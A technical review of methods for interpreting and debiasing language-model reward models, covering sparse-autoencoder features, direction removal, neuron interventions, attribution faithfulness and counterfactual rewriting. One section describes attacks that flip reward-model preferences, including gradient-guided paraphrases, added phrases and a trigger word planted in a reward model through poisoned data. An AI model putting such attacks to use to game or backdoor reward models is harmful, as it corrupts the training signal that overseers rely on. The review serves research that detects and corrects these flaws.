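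Gradients provide no extra information at this layer because the gradient of r with respect to h is w everywhere. Gradient times input, integrated gradients (IG) and Shapley values with all features at zero as the baseline, and single ablations therefore all give fᵢ(w · dᵢ). These methods can disagree only if something nonlinear lies between the features and the score.

At an earlier layer, fᵢ(w · dᵢ) measures only the feature's direct contribution to the score and ignores its effects through later layers. Features at positions before the last token have no direct contribution, but they can still affect the score through attention. The usual remedy is to replace w with the gradient of the score, as *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* does.

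### A reward model built on sparse features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, instead remove the later layers. Their model, SARM, keeps the first half of a Llama 3 model, passes the last token's hidden state through an SAE's encoder, and computes

r = Σ wᵢzᵢ

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i and wᵢ is a learned weight. SARM never reconstructs the hidden state, so there is no error term. The largest version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active at once, and their contributions add up to the score exactly.

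Zhang and colleagues trained the SAE on about a billion tokens of web text. They used only the last token of each sentence because they wanted features for what a passage means instead of for single words. They then froze the encoder and trained the layers below it and the weights above it on about 80,000 preference pairs.

The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that checks whether reward models pick the better response. The Skywork model that Nadaf examined scored 71.8. SARM's score fell to 68.4 when a randomly initialised layer replaced the SAE encoder. The comparison doesn't include the same shortened network with an ordinary reward head, so it's unclear how much the SAE itself raises or lowers the score. Dropping half the layers isn't essential, since a smaller 28-layer model scored 62.5 with the SAE at layer 14 and 62.9 with it at layer 28.

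The sum is exact, but the feature names may be wrong. GPT-4o named each feature after reading texts that activate it. It linked feature 60427, which has a positive weight, to communication, privacy and ethics. Zhang and colleagues list the feature under "ethical considerations", but one of its three example texts is a stock closing line that invites further questions, so it may partly reward polite endings. The same sentence about reusable code appears among the examples for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some features may have unclear meanings.

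Reward training can also change which texts activate a feature, because the encoder is frozen but the layers below it are not. If longer responses tend to win in the preference data, those layers could learn to activate the "ethics" feature on long responses. The contributions would still add up exactly, but a length bias would be labeled "ethics". Comparing the texts that activate each feature before and after reward training would help detect this.

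Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Scores rose for the chosen responses to safety prompts and barely changed for everything else. Changing a feature's weight can only affect responses in which that feature is active, so this shows that the feature is fairly selective. They report the shift in scores, but not whether the model ranked more pairs correctly.

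### Features that separate chosen from rejected responses

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, look for safety features in ordinary reward models. They trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs, then trained SAEs with 16,384 features three quarters of the way through the networks. For each feature, they added up its activations over all chosen responses (H⁺) and all rejected ones (H⁻) and computed

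sᵢ = (Hᵢ⁺ − Hᵢ⁻) / (Hᵢ⁺ + Hᵢ⁻ + C)

C is the average of H⁺ + H⁻ over all features, and it stops rare features from getting extreme scores. If H⁺ is 300, H⁻ is 100 and C is 100, the score is 0.4. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest scores of either sign for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 with the top rating.

The reward doesn't appear in this formula, so a feature can score highly even if the rest of the network ignores it.

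Shi and colleagues tested the features by altering training data instead of ablating the features. They scored each preference pair by how strongly the safety features favoured the chosen response, reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, and trained new reward models. The table shows the larger model's scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, with 5% of labels reversed.

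| How they chose the pairs | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| By difference in reward | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By safety features | 75.1 | 90.5 |

The features picked out the pairs that teach safety much more precisely than the reward did. Reversing the labels of only about 500 pairs, or 0.5%, lowered safety to 86.9. This is good evidence that the features capture what is safe or unsafe in the data, but it doesn't show how much any feature adds to a particular score.

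Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs raised the safety score from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger model and from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller one. These gains may be partly noise, because reversing a random 0.5% of labels also raised the smaller model's score, from 92.3 to 93.2, when any effect should have been harmful.

GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful material, although its sᵢ of +0.59 means it is more active in the chosen, safer responses. The feature may respond to any discussion of harm, including refusals that name the harm. Human raters agreed with GPT-4o's safety ratings for over 80% of 500 features, but they rated only how relevant each feature was to safety. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o was right about whether a feature represents safe or harmful content.

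### Preferences that flip under paraphrase

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies preferences that reverse when the wording changes, supposedly without changing the meaning. One attack ranks the tokens of both responses by the length of their gradients, has GPT-4o reword the text at the top positions, and repeats this until the preference flips. Another adds a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. A third adds a trigger word to the prompt given to a reward model trained on poisoned data.

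The paraphrases aren't always neutral. In one example, advice to a person who drinks to feel better gains an opening "Wow" and calls alcohol their "go-to for unwinding". A human judge might like this version less too.

The paper calls a feature unstable if an attack that flips preferences changes the average size of the gap between the feature's values on the two responses, |f⁺ − f⁻|, by more than a threshold. Because of the absolute value, a feature whose difference goes from +2 to −2 counts as stable, even though its effect on the preference may have reversed.

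A small classifier used these gaps at layer 12 to tell the original pairs from the attacked ones. On paraphrases of Anthropic's HH data, it was 92 to 95% accurate across four reward models, compared with 51 to 56% for a classifier that used the hidden states directly. The SAE computes its features from the hidden state, so it can't add information about a single token. But the method averages over tokens after encoding, so a feature that is active on only a few tokens may remain detectable when averaging the hidden states would obscure it.

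GPT-4o wrote all the paraphrases, so the classifier may only be detecting GPT-4o's style. A better test would compare paraphrases that flipped the preference with paraphrases that didn't.

The paper tries two ways of restoring the original preferences. One suppresses the features whose activations rose most under attack. The other leaves the network unchanged and adds a learned linear function of the features to the score. The table gives the share of flipped HH preferences that each method corrected, with the resulting RewardBench 2 score in brackets.

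| Reward model (original RewardBench 2 score) | Attack | Suppressing features | Learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B (87.0) | Paraphrase | 29.5% (81.4) | 20.5% (87.1) |
| Skywork, Llama 8B (87.0) | Added phrases | 25.2% (81.3) | 81.3% (86.4) |
| Skywork, Qwen 4B (83.0) | Paraphrase | 44.0% (59.6) | 33.3% (83.0) |
| Skywork, Qwen 4B (83.0) | Added phrases | 60.5% (57.9) | 95.2% (82.6) |
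| Poisoned 7B model (41.8) | Trigger word | 95.1% (41.3) | 21.3% (41.5) |

For the trigger word, suppressing the features corrected nearly all the flips, so they clearly matter. Features can also be very good at detecting a failure without being its main cause. For paraphrases, they identify an attack about 95% of the time in the two Skywork models, but suppressing the ones that rose most corrects fewer than half of the flips.

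The large drop on the Qwen model is probably due to reconstruction error. Suppression replaces the hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction of it, minus the unwanted features. The Qwen model's RewardBench 2 score fell to between 57.9 and 59.8 in all four combinations of attack and dataset. The features were chosen separately for each combination, but all four used the reconstruction. The score stayed between 82.6 and 84.3 with the learned correction, which doesn't use the reconstruction.

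### Removing a direction from the last layer

A researcher who already suspects a particular bias can look for its direction without an SAE. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this for five reward models. For length, they collected the final hidden states of long and short correct answers to the same school maths questions, subtracted the average for short answers from the average for long ones, and scaled the result to length 1. Calling this direction p, they removed it from every hidden state:

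h′ = h − (p · h)p

With a linear reward head, the new score is

r′ = r − (p · h)(w · p)

This is the same as replacing the reward direction w with w − (w · p)p, so the change in score is just a projection, as with the concept vectors in reward-lens. The useful question is therefore whether a direction found on maths answers also reduces bias elsewhere.

Removing the direction from an older model based on DeBERTa reduced the rank correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. Several newer models penalised correct answers to the maths questions for being long, perhaps because their developers had tried to remove the usual bias towards length. Removing the direction made these models more favourable to long responses, and the correlation for Skywork's 8B Llama model rose from 0.27 to 0.31.

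Fein and colleagues also used the corrected models to choose the best of 64 responses. On general prompts, with a direction derived from similar prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On maths questions it fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues describe this as non-inferior, but they used a generous margin of 5 points, roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. The 0.8-point loss is small enough that the result doesn't depend on that margin.

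Other biases were harder to isolate. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average, and removing a hedging direction reduced this penalty. Fein and colleagues also removed directions for stated confidence, then measured the correlation between the confidence level a model preferred and whether its chosen answer was correct. The correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's 8B Qwen model, but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for its 8B Llama model. In the Llama model, those directions apparently contained useful information as well as bias.

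The models agreed with a user's wrong suggestion 24 to 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Fein and colleagues found no direction they could remove to reduce this sycophancy without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. A single direction can't separate agreement with right users from agreement with wrong ones if the model represents both in nearly the same way.

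### Replacing neurons with their medians

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, intervene on individual neurons throughout the network. They measured five properties of 500 responses: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For each property, they selected the neurons whose activations at the last token had the strongest positive and negative rank correlations with it. Before scoring a new response, their method sets each of these neurons to its median activation.

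The method changed about 21,000 neurons in a 2-billion-parameter model and about 1,900 out of 2.2 million in the larger FsfairX. The table shows FsfairX's accuracy on RewardBench, with a simple penalty of 0.001 points per character for comparison.

| Version | Longer response is better | Shorter response is better | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.14% | 77.93% | 86.68% |
| Neurons set to medians | 95.25% | 78.02% | 86.80% |
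| Length penalty | 93.45% | 85.12% | 89.67% |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method avoids the trade-off between the first two columns, but the method hardly changed the bias in this model. The percentages in the middle column are consistent with a subset of 1,210 pairs, which would make the improvement a single pair. The length penalty lost 1.7 points in one of the two columns and gained 7.2 in the other. On the smaller model, the neuron method raised accuracy from 45.7% to 47.6% on pairs from another benchmark, RM-Bench, in which the worse response has the more attractive style.

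The results for trained policies were better. When FsfairX labelled the preference data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the neuron method raised the policy's AlpacaEval win rate from 49.7% to 51.2%, and its length-corrected win rate from 37.8% to 39.5%. The reward model's length bias had barely fallen, so it's hard to attribute these gains to that change. Setting the same number of randomly chosen neurons to their medians would show whether the choice of neurons matters.

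The selection step may explain the weak effect on FsfairX, because a neuron's activation can rise with length without influencing the score much. Most of the selected neurons were also in early layers, so later layers may recover the same information by other routes. Attribution patching would instead rank neurons by their estimated effect on the score.

### Probe weights against SHAP and integrated gradients

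In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attributions of sparse features with the effects of changing those features. They used GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and an SAE with 32,768 features at layer 7. The task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two small models, called probes, to predict sentiment from the SAE features. One was linear and the other was a network with a single hidden layer. They used SHAP, IG and gradient times input to attribute each probe's output to the features, then averaged the attributions over 2,000 sentences. To measure real effects, they raised the activation of one feature at a time in GPT-2 and recorded how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.

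The table gives rank correlations between attributions and effects over 116 features. "Size" ignores signs and "direction" keeps them.

| Method | Linear probe: size | Linear probe: direction | Network probe: size | Network probe: direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| IG | 0.256 | −0.054 | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Gradient times input | 0.256 | −0.054 | 0.197 | −0.031 |
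| Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 | −0.011 | – |

After correction for multiple tests, only the values of 0.256, 0.278, 0.279 and 0.410 were significant. SHAP and IG were therefore weakly related to the size of the effects and unrelated to their direction, while the linear probe's weights predicted direction fairly well.

Averaging explains much of the failure on direction. For a linear probe, the three attribution methods are identical, and the average attribution of feature j is

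Φⱼ = wⱼ(x̄ⱼ − μⱼ)

where wⱼ is the probe's weight, x̄ⱼ is the feature's average activation on the 2,000 sentences and μⱼ is its average on 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same dataset, so x̄ⱼ − μⱼ is mostly sampling noise and its sign is close to a coin toss. Suppose the weight is +2 and the averages are 0.50 and 0.53. The attribution is −0.06, although raising the feature always raises the probe's output. The size of Φⱼ is more informative, because large weights and highly variable features tend to produce larger values.

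This problem is less severe for single-sentence attributions. Among active features, SHAP values for one sentence had a weak average correlation of +0.14 with the direction of ablation effects under the linear probe, while the averaged values had a correlation of −0.31.

These correlations don't estimate how accurate IG would be on a reward model. The attributions explained a probe, while the interventions measured GPT-2's choice of next word, so even a perfect explanation of the probe could correlate poorly with the interventions' effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison deliberately, because people use probes to learn about the underlying language model. With a reward model, IG and ablation can both use the model's own score, so no probe is needed. The closest equivalent of a probe weight is w · dᵢ, which gives the exact direction of a last-layer feature's effect.

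Some of the findings probably do carry over to reward models. Signed attributions averaged over a dataset, with that dataset's own mean as the baseline, will lose their direction there too. Agreement between methods is also poor evidence of faithfulness. On the network probe, attributions from SHAP, IG and gradient times input correlated at 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but at no more than 0.28 with the measured effects.

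Attributions are also likely to be less reliable when text is missing. Xie and Al-Moubayed added a sentiment clause to some sentences and deleted the sentiment word from others, then checked whether attributions could pick out the features whose activations had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions. A reward model may give a response a low score because the response leaves out a warning, and contributions from the text that is present may not reveal this.

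### From features back to words

An exact split of the score among features doesn't show which words activated them. In SARM, half a transformer lies between the text and the features, so finding those words takes gradients or masking. A researcher could apply IG to the activation zᵢ instead of the score and multiply the result by wᵢ. If a feature contributes 1.2 points more than it does on the baseline text, this method might attribute 0.9 of those points to a closing offer of help. Because IG is linear, summing each word's attributions over all features gives its IG attribution for the score itself.

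SARM's encoder keeps only the 192 strongest activations and sets the rest to zero, so one feature can suddenly replace another as the input moves along IG's path. At that moment both features have the same strength z before the cut-off, so the score jumps by z(w_in − w_out), where w_in and w_out are the weights of the incoming and outgoing features. The gradients on either side don't include this jump. The attributions can therefore miss part of the change in score, leaving a gap in the completeness check that more steps wouldn't close. Masking whole phrases avoids this problem because it compares actual scores and contributions before and after each change.

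## Checking explanations by rewriting the response

Masking "Great question!" leaves a gap in the response, and the gap itself may change the reward model's score. Replacing the phrase with something like "Here are my comments" keeps the text fluent. Rewriting can also test whether a property, such as flattery, raises the score however it is worded, whereas deletion-based metrics measure how much the score depends on the tokens at certain positions. Some properties, such as vagueness, don't belong to any particular tokens. Riggs wrote his test responses for sparse features by hand, but a language model can produce thousands.

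### Rewriting one attribute at a time

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) explains a preference by rewriting each response and checking whether the preference flips. The method uses a fixed list of 15 attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words, then rewrites the text around them to make the chosen response worse or the rejected one better. A rewrite y′ of the chosen response y⁺ is a counterfactual if it scores below the rejected response y⁻, so that r(x, y′) < r(x, y⁻) and the preference flips. Otherwise it is a semifactual.

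Jiang and colleagues tested their method on three small reward models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters. The method found counterfactuals for both responses in 69% of comparisons about harmlessness, 80% of those about helpfulness and 33% of those with much longer responses. Two methods that edit text without a target attribute did so in at most 26%. The gap is partly by design, since only Jiang and colleagues' method is meant to push against the original preference.

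The share of comparisons that an attribute flips gives a rough profile of each reward model. Only one of the three models had trained on the harmlessness data, and its preferences on that data were the most sensitive to harmful content, which is encouraging. The rewrites also exposed strange behaviour. When a user asked about betting on dog fights, this model preferred the response that avoided the question, but its score for that response rose when the rewrite added disrespectful language. Jiang and colleagues found similar behaviour in two 8-billion-parameter models.

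Flip rates depend on the original gap as well as on the attribute. If a rewrite lowers the chosen response's score by 1.5, it flips a preference of 1 point but not one of 2 points. A model with large gaps will therefore look insensitive to every attribute. The average change in standardised scores avoids this problem.

### The rewriter's own edits

A language model told to change one property of a response usually changes others too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o corrects typos even when told to change nothing else. If the reward model penalizes typos, the correction distorts the measured effect of the intended change.

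Their solution is to rewrite twice. Suppose y has the property. The first rewrite, y′, removes it, and the second, y″, starts from y′ and puts it back. The estimated effect of the property is

r(y″) − r(y′)

instead of r(y) − r(y′). Both texts have now passed through GPT-4o, so its habits should affect both scores and cancel.

To test this, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and left the others alone. Starting with a vowel shouldn't affect the score. One review with added typos scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore suggests that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of 0. Over the whole dataset,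 the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the number of typos increased, while the single-rewrite estimate drifted.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if the unwanted edits don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of everything else. The first assumption is easy to violate. If GPT-4o makes a response colder whenever it removes flattery and warmer whenever it adds it, the change in warmth doesn't cancel. Adding a property often adds words too, so a length bias can remain after both rewrites.

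The correction still matters in practice. For several leading reward models, double rewriting gave much smaller length effects than simply comparing long responses with short ones. Reber and colleagues suggest that the apparent length bias may be mostly an artifact of such comparisons.

### Pairs that isolate one bias

An effect on the score isn't necessarily a flaw, since people may like the property too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore compared reward models' preferences with people's on the same controlled pairs. They used double rewriting to make pairs that differ mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. For each bias, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and their majority vote counted as the human preference. All four reward models were trained on the same Skywork preference data.

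Two measures summarise the results. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the bias. Miscalibration is the share in which the model's choice conflicts with the human majority. The reward models' miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the five biases. Random guessing would give 50%, so the models did only moderately better than chance on these pairs.

Miscalibration varied widely around the average. It was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, but only 12.6% for list formatting, where people preferred the lists about as often as the models did. For sycophancy it was 40.6%, even though the reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did. A model can match people's overall rate and still disagree with them about which response is better in individual pairs. Three general-purpose chat models acting as judges did much worse on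 this bias, choosing the sycophantic version in about 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

Some of the 39.4% is probably noise in the human labels. The two versions in a pair are meant to be equally good in other respects, so people may have had only weak preferences between them, and three votes don't reliably settle a close question.

Bharadwaj and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training data. When only one response in a training pair used a list, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time. Fine-tuning the reward models on pairs with a bias artificially added to the rejected response lowered average miscalibration to 32.5%. Miscalibration fell most for vagueness and jargon, but rose slightly for list formatting and sycophancy because the models overcorrected.

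### Learning explanations from counterfactual preferences

All these methods need someone to name the properties in advance. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to propose them. The model reads a prompt and two responses, then writes short explanations such as "provides a step-by-step explanation of the solution process".

Training has two stages. In the first, the explainer learns to imitate explanations that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 response pairs. In the second, it generates several candidate explanations for each of 4,000 pairs, and another language model tests each candidate with two rewrites:

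- ADD introduces or strengthens the property in the lower-scoring response. It succeeds if the score rises.
- REMOVE takes the property out of the higher-scoring response or weakens it. It succeeds if the score falls.

Candidates that pass both tests become the preferred outputs, and an equal number of the others become the rejected outputs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the explainer on these preferences, making preferred outputs more likely without needing a separate reward model. The explainer therefore learns which explanations to give from the target reward model's scores.

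In one example, two responses gave wrong answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. The first showed its steps and got 24, while the second just gave 4. The reward model scored the first 4.8 and the second 2.4. Adding steps to the short response raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.6. The reward model apparently gives higher scores for visible working, even when the working is wrong.

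For the evaluation, He and colleagues generated three explanations for each of 300 new pairs. The table shows how often explanations from a 4-billion-parameter explainer passed both tests. The figures in brackets show how often a judge who knew only the explanation's criterion picked the higher-scoring response.

| Source of the explanations | FsfairX | Skywork-V2 1.7B | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
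| Jiang and colleagues' attributes | 21.1% (74.5%) | 23.1% (72.1%) | 19.2% (73.7%) |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% (74.6%) | 35.0% (79.2%) | 38.1% (76.9%) |
| RewardExplainer before DPO | 32.3% (73.6%) | 27.1% (60.8%) | 38.0% (78.5%) |
| RewardExplainer after DPO | 48.4% (91.6%) | 41.4% (86.2%) | 42.9% (86.8%) |

Feedback from the reward model helps. On RM-Mistral-7B, the advantage over GPT-4o was 5.6 to 6.8 percentage points across three training runs, so it doesn't come from one lucky run. But even the best explainer fails at least one test in more than half of cases.

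The comparison with the older method, by Jiang and colleagues, is unfair. Their method rewrites the responses for every attribute and checks which rewrites change the preference. In this comparison, GPT-4o instead picked three attributes from their list after reading each pair, so the first row measures how well GPT-4o guesses which attributes matter.

It is also unclear how much of RewardExplainer's gain comes from better identifying what the reward model rewards. An explanation can only pass if it describes a real difference between the two responses, which He and colleagues check before rewriting. The FsfairX results are consistent with pass rates calculated over all 900 explanations, so those that failed the check probably count as failures. A crude adjustment, dividing each pass rate by the figure in brackets, gives 48%, 44% and 50% for GPT-4o, and 53%, 48% and 49% for the final explainer.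 Much of the improvement may therefore come from describing the two responses more accurately.

The tests are also lenient, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If rewrites moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of explanations would pass both tests. The pass rate for irrelevant explanations could be higher, since almost any competent edit might improve a bad response or damage a good one. A better control would run ADD and REMOVE with an explanation taken from an unrelated pair. He and colleagues tried random edits only when comparing the quality of rewrites.

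Two AI judges gave the rewrites average scores above 9 out of 10 for changing the target property and little else, but two of the published examples also made other changes that could affect the score. One ADD rewrite, meant to mention the source of the information, turned "FM system" into "According to the statement, FM systems". The score rose by 1.2, but the rewrite also corrected the singular to the plural that the question called for. Another ADD rewrite replaced an irrelevant question about the moon with a request for clarification, and the score rose by 2.5. Removing a similar request from the better response lowered its score by only 0.3, so removing the moon question may explain much of the 2.5-point rise.

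He and colleagues also used the explanations to reduce bias. They collected properties that seemed to mislead each reward model, had GPT-4o write them into rejected responses, and fine-tuned the models on the resulting pairs. FsfairX's score on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 77.8. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8, so more than half the gain came from extra training, as it did for the other two models.

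### Scoring every one-token response

Measuring the effect of changing a one-word answer doesn't require a rewriter or an attribution estimate. The exhaustive search by Christian and colleagues scores every candidate answer, so the effect of swapping one for another is the difference between their scores.

Two models from the same developer ranked answers quite differently. When asked for the "greatest thing ever", one ranked "LOVE" first and the other "freedom". The second model gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary, just above a fragment of programming code. Scores also varied more among good answers than among bad ones. When the models were asked for the worst thing instead, the rankings didn't simply reverse, because many tokens were bad answers to both questions.

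The preference for common words may partly reflect sentiment, because positive words tend to be common. When Christian and colleagues controlled for sentiment, the effect was significant in eight of the ten models for the "worst" prompt but in only five for the "greatest" prompt.

They also had the models rank about 7,500 people, things and concepts that users of a public website had compared. The models' rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the users' rankings and 0.55 with one another. Some disagreement with the users is expected, because they aren't a representative sample and they saw pictures.

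At 1,000 responses per second, scoring every token in a 256,000-token vocabulary as a one-token response takes about four minutes. Scoring all two-token responses would take two years, and all three-token responses about 530,000 years. For longer text, Christian and colleagues used gradients to suggest token swaps and scored the resulting responses exactly. That search can find text with extreme scores, but it can't establish that those scores are the highest possible, and many of its results are ungrammatical. One-token scores also don't predict what a word adds to a paragraph, where its effect depends on the other words.

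### What rewriting can't locate

Suppose a reward model's score falls by 0.4 when a neutral opening replaces "Great question!" The model might be responding to the praise, to the exclamation mark, or to a phrase that often opened the preferred responses in its training data. More rewrites can separate these possibilities, for example by keeping the praise and dropping the exclamation mark. But rewrites can't distinguish between two networks that give every text the same score but compute it differently. Finding the layer or feature responsible still requires ablation or patching, and controlled pairs of equal length would be good inputs for those methods.

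### Scoring token attributions against rewrites

None of the studies discussed here used such rewrites to test token attributions on a reward model, but the test proposed below would be straightforward.

Start with properties that sit in a few words, such as compliments, disclaimers or jargon. For each response, make a double-rewritten pair, with y″ containing the property and y′ lacking it. Run the attribution method on both and mark the tokens that differ. The predicted effect of the property is the total attribution of the changed tokens in y″ minus that of the changed tokens in y′:

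Δ̂ = Σ a″ (changed tokens) − Σ a′ (changed tokens)

The measured effect is Δ = r(y″) − r(y′). The predicted effect subtracts the neutral wording's summed attributions because that wording also contributes to the reward. If the attributions against a padding baseline sum to 0.8 for "Great question!" and 0.3 for "Here are my comments", the predicted effect of the swap is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

For a complete method such as integrated gradients, the error has an exact form:

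Δ − Δ̂ = Σ (a″ − a′) (shared tokens) + r(b″) − r(b′)

where b″ and b′ are the two baselines. If the responses have the same length, the baselines cancel, and the whole error comes from words that didn't change but received different credit. In the example, suppose the shared words get 1.9 points next to the compliment and 2.2 next to the neutral opening. The true effect is then 0.2 and the error is −0.3. A large error of this kind would show that the compliment interacts with the rest of the response, so a single number for it is misleading.

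Over many pairs, a researcher could report the average error, how often the sign is right, and the rank correlation between Δ̂ and Δ. The results would need three controls:

- Paraphrases that keep the property, which show how much the score moves when only the wording changes.
- Attributions shuffled among the tokens, which show how well a method would do by chance.
- A second rewriting model from another developer, which shows whether the results depend on one model's style.

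Because the predictions use both responses, this tests whether a method credits the right parts of the response, not whether it can forecast the effect of an unseen edit. To test forecasting, the researcher would attribute only y″ and check whether rewriting phrases with larger totals lowers the score more. This version is closer to how developers would use attributions, but it puts methods with a padding baseline at a disadvantage because the neutral wording's contribution to the score is unknown.

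Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. At that price, testing five phrases in each of 200 responses, with three double rewrites per phrase, would cost about $7. Running integrated gradients with 50 steps on the 6,000 resulting texts would take 300,000 forward and backward passes, which is feasible for a reward model with 8 billion parameters.
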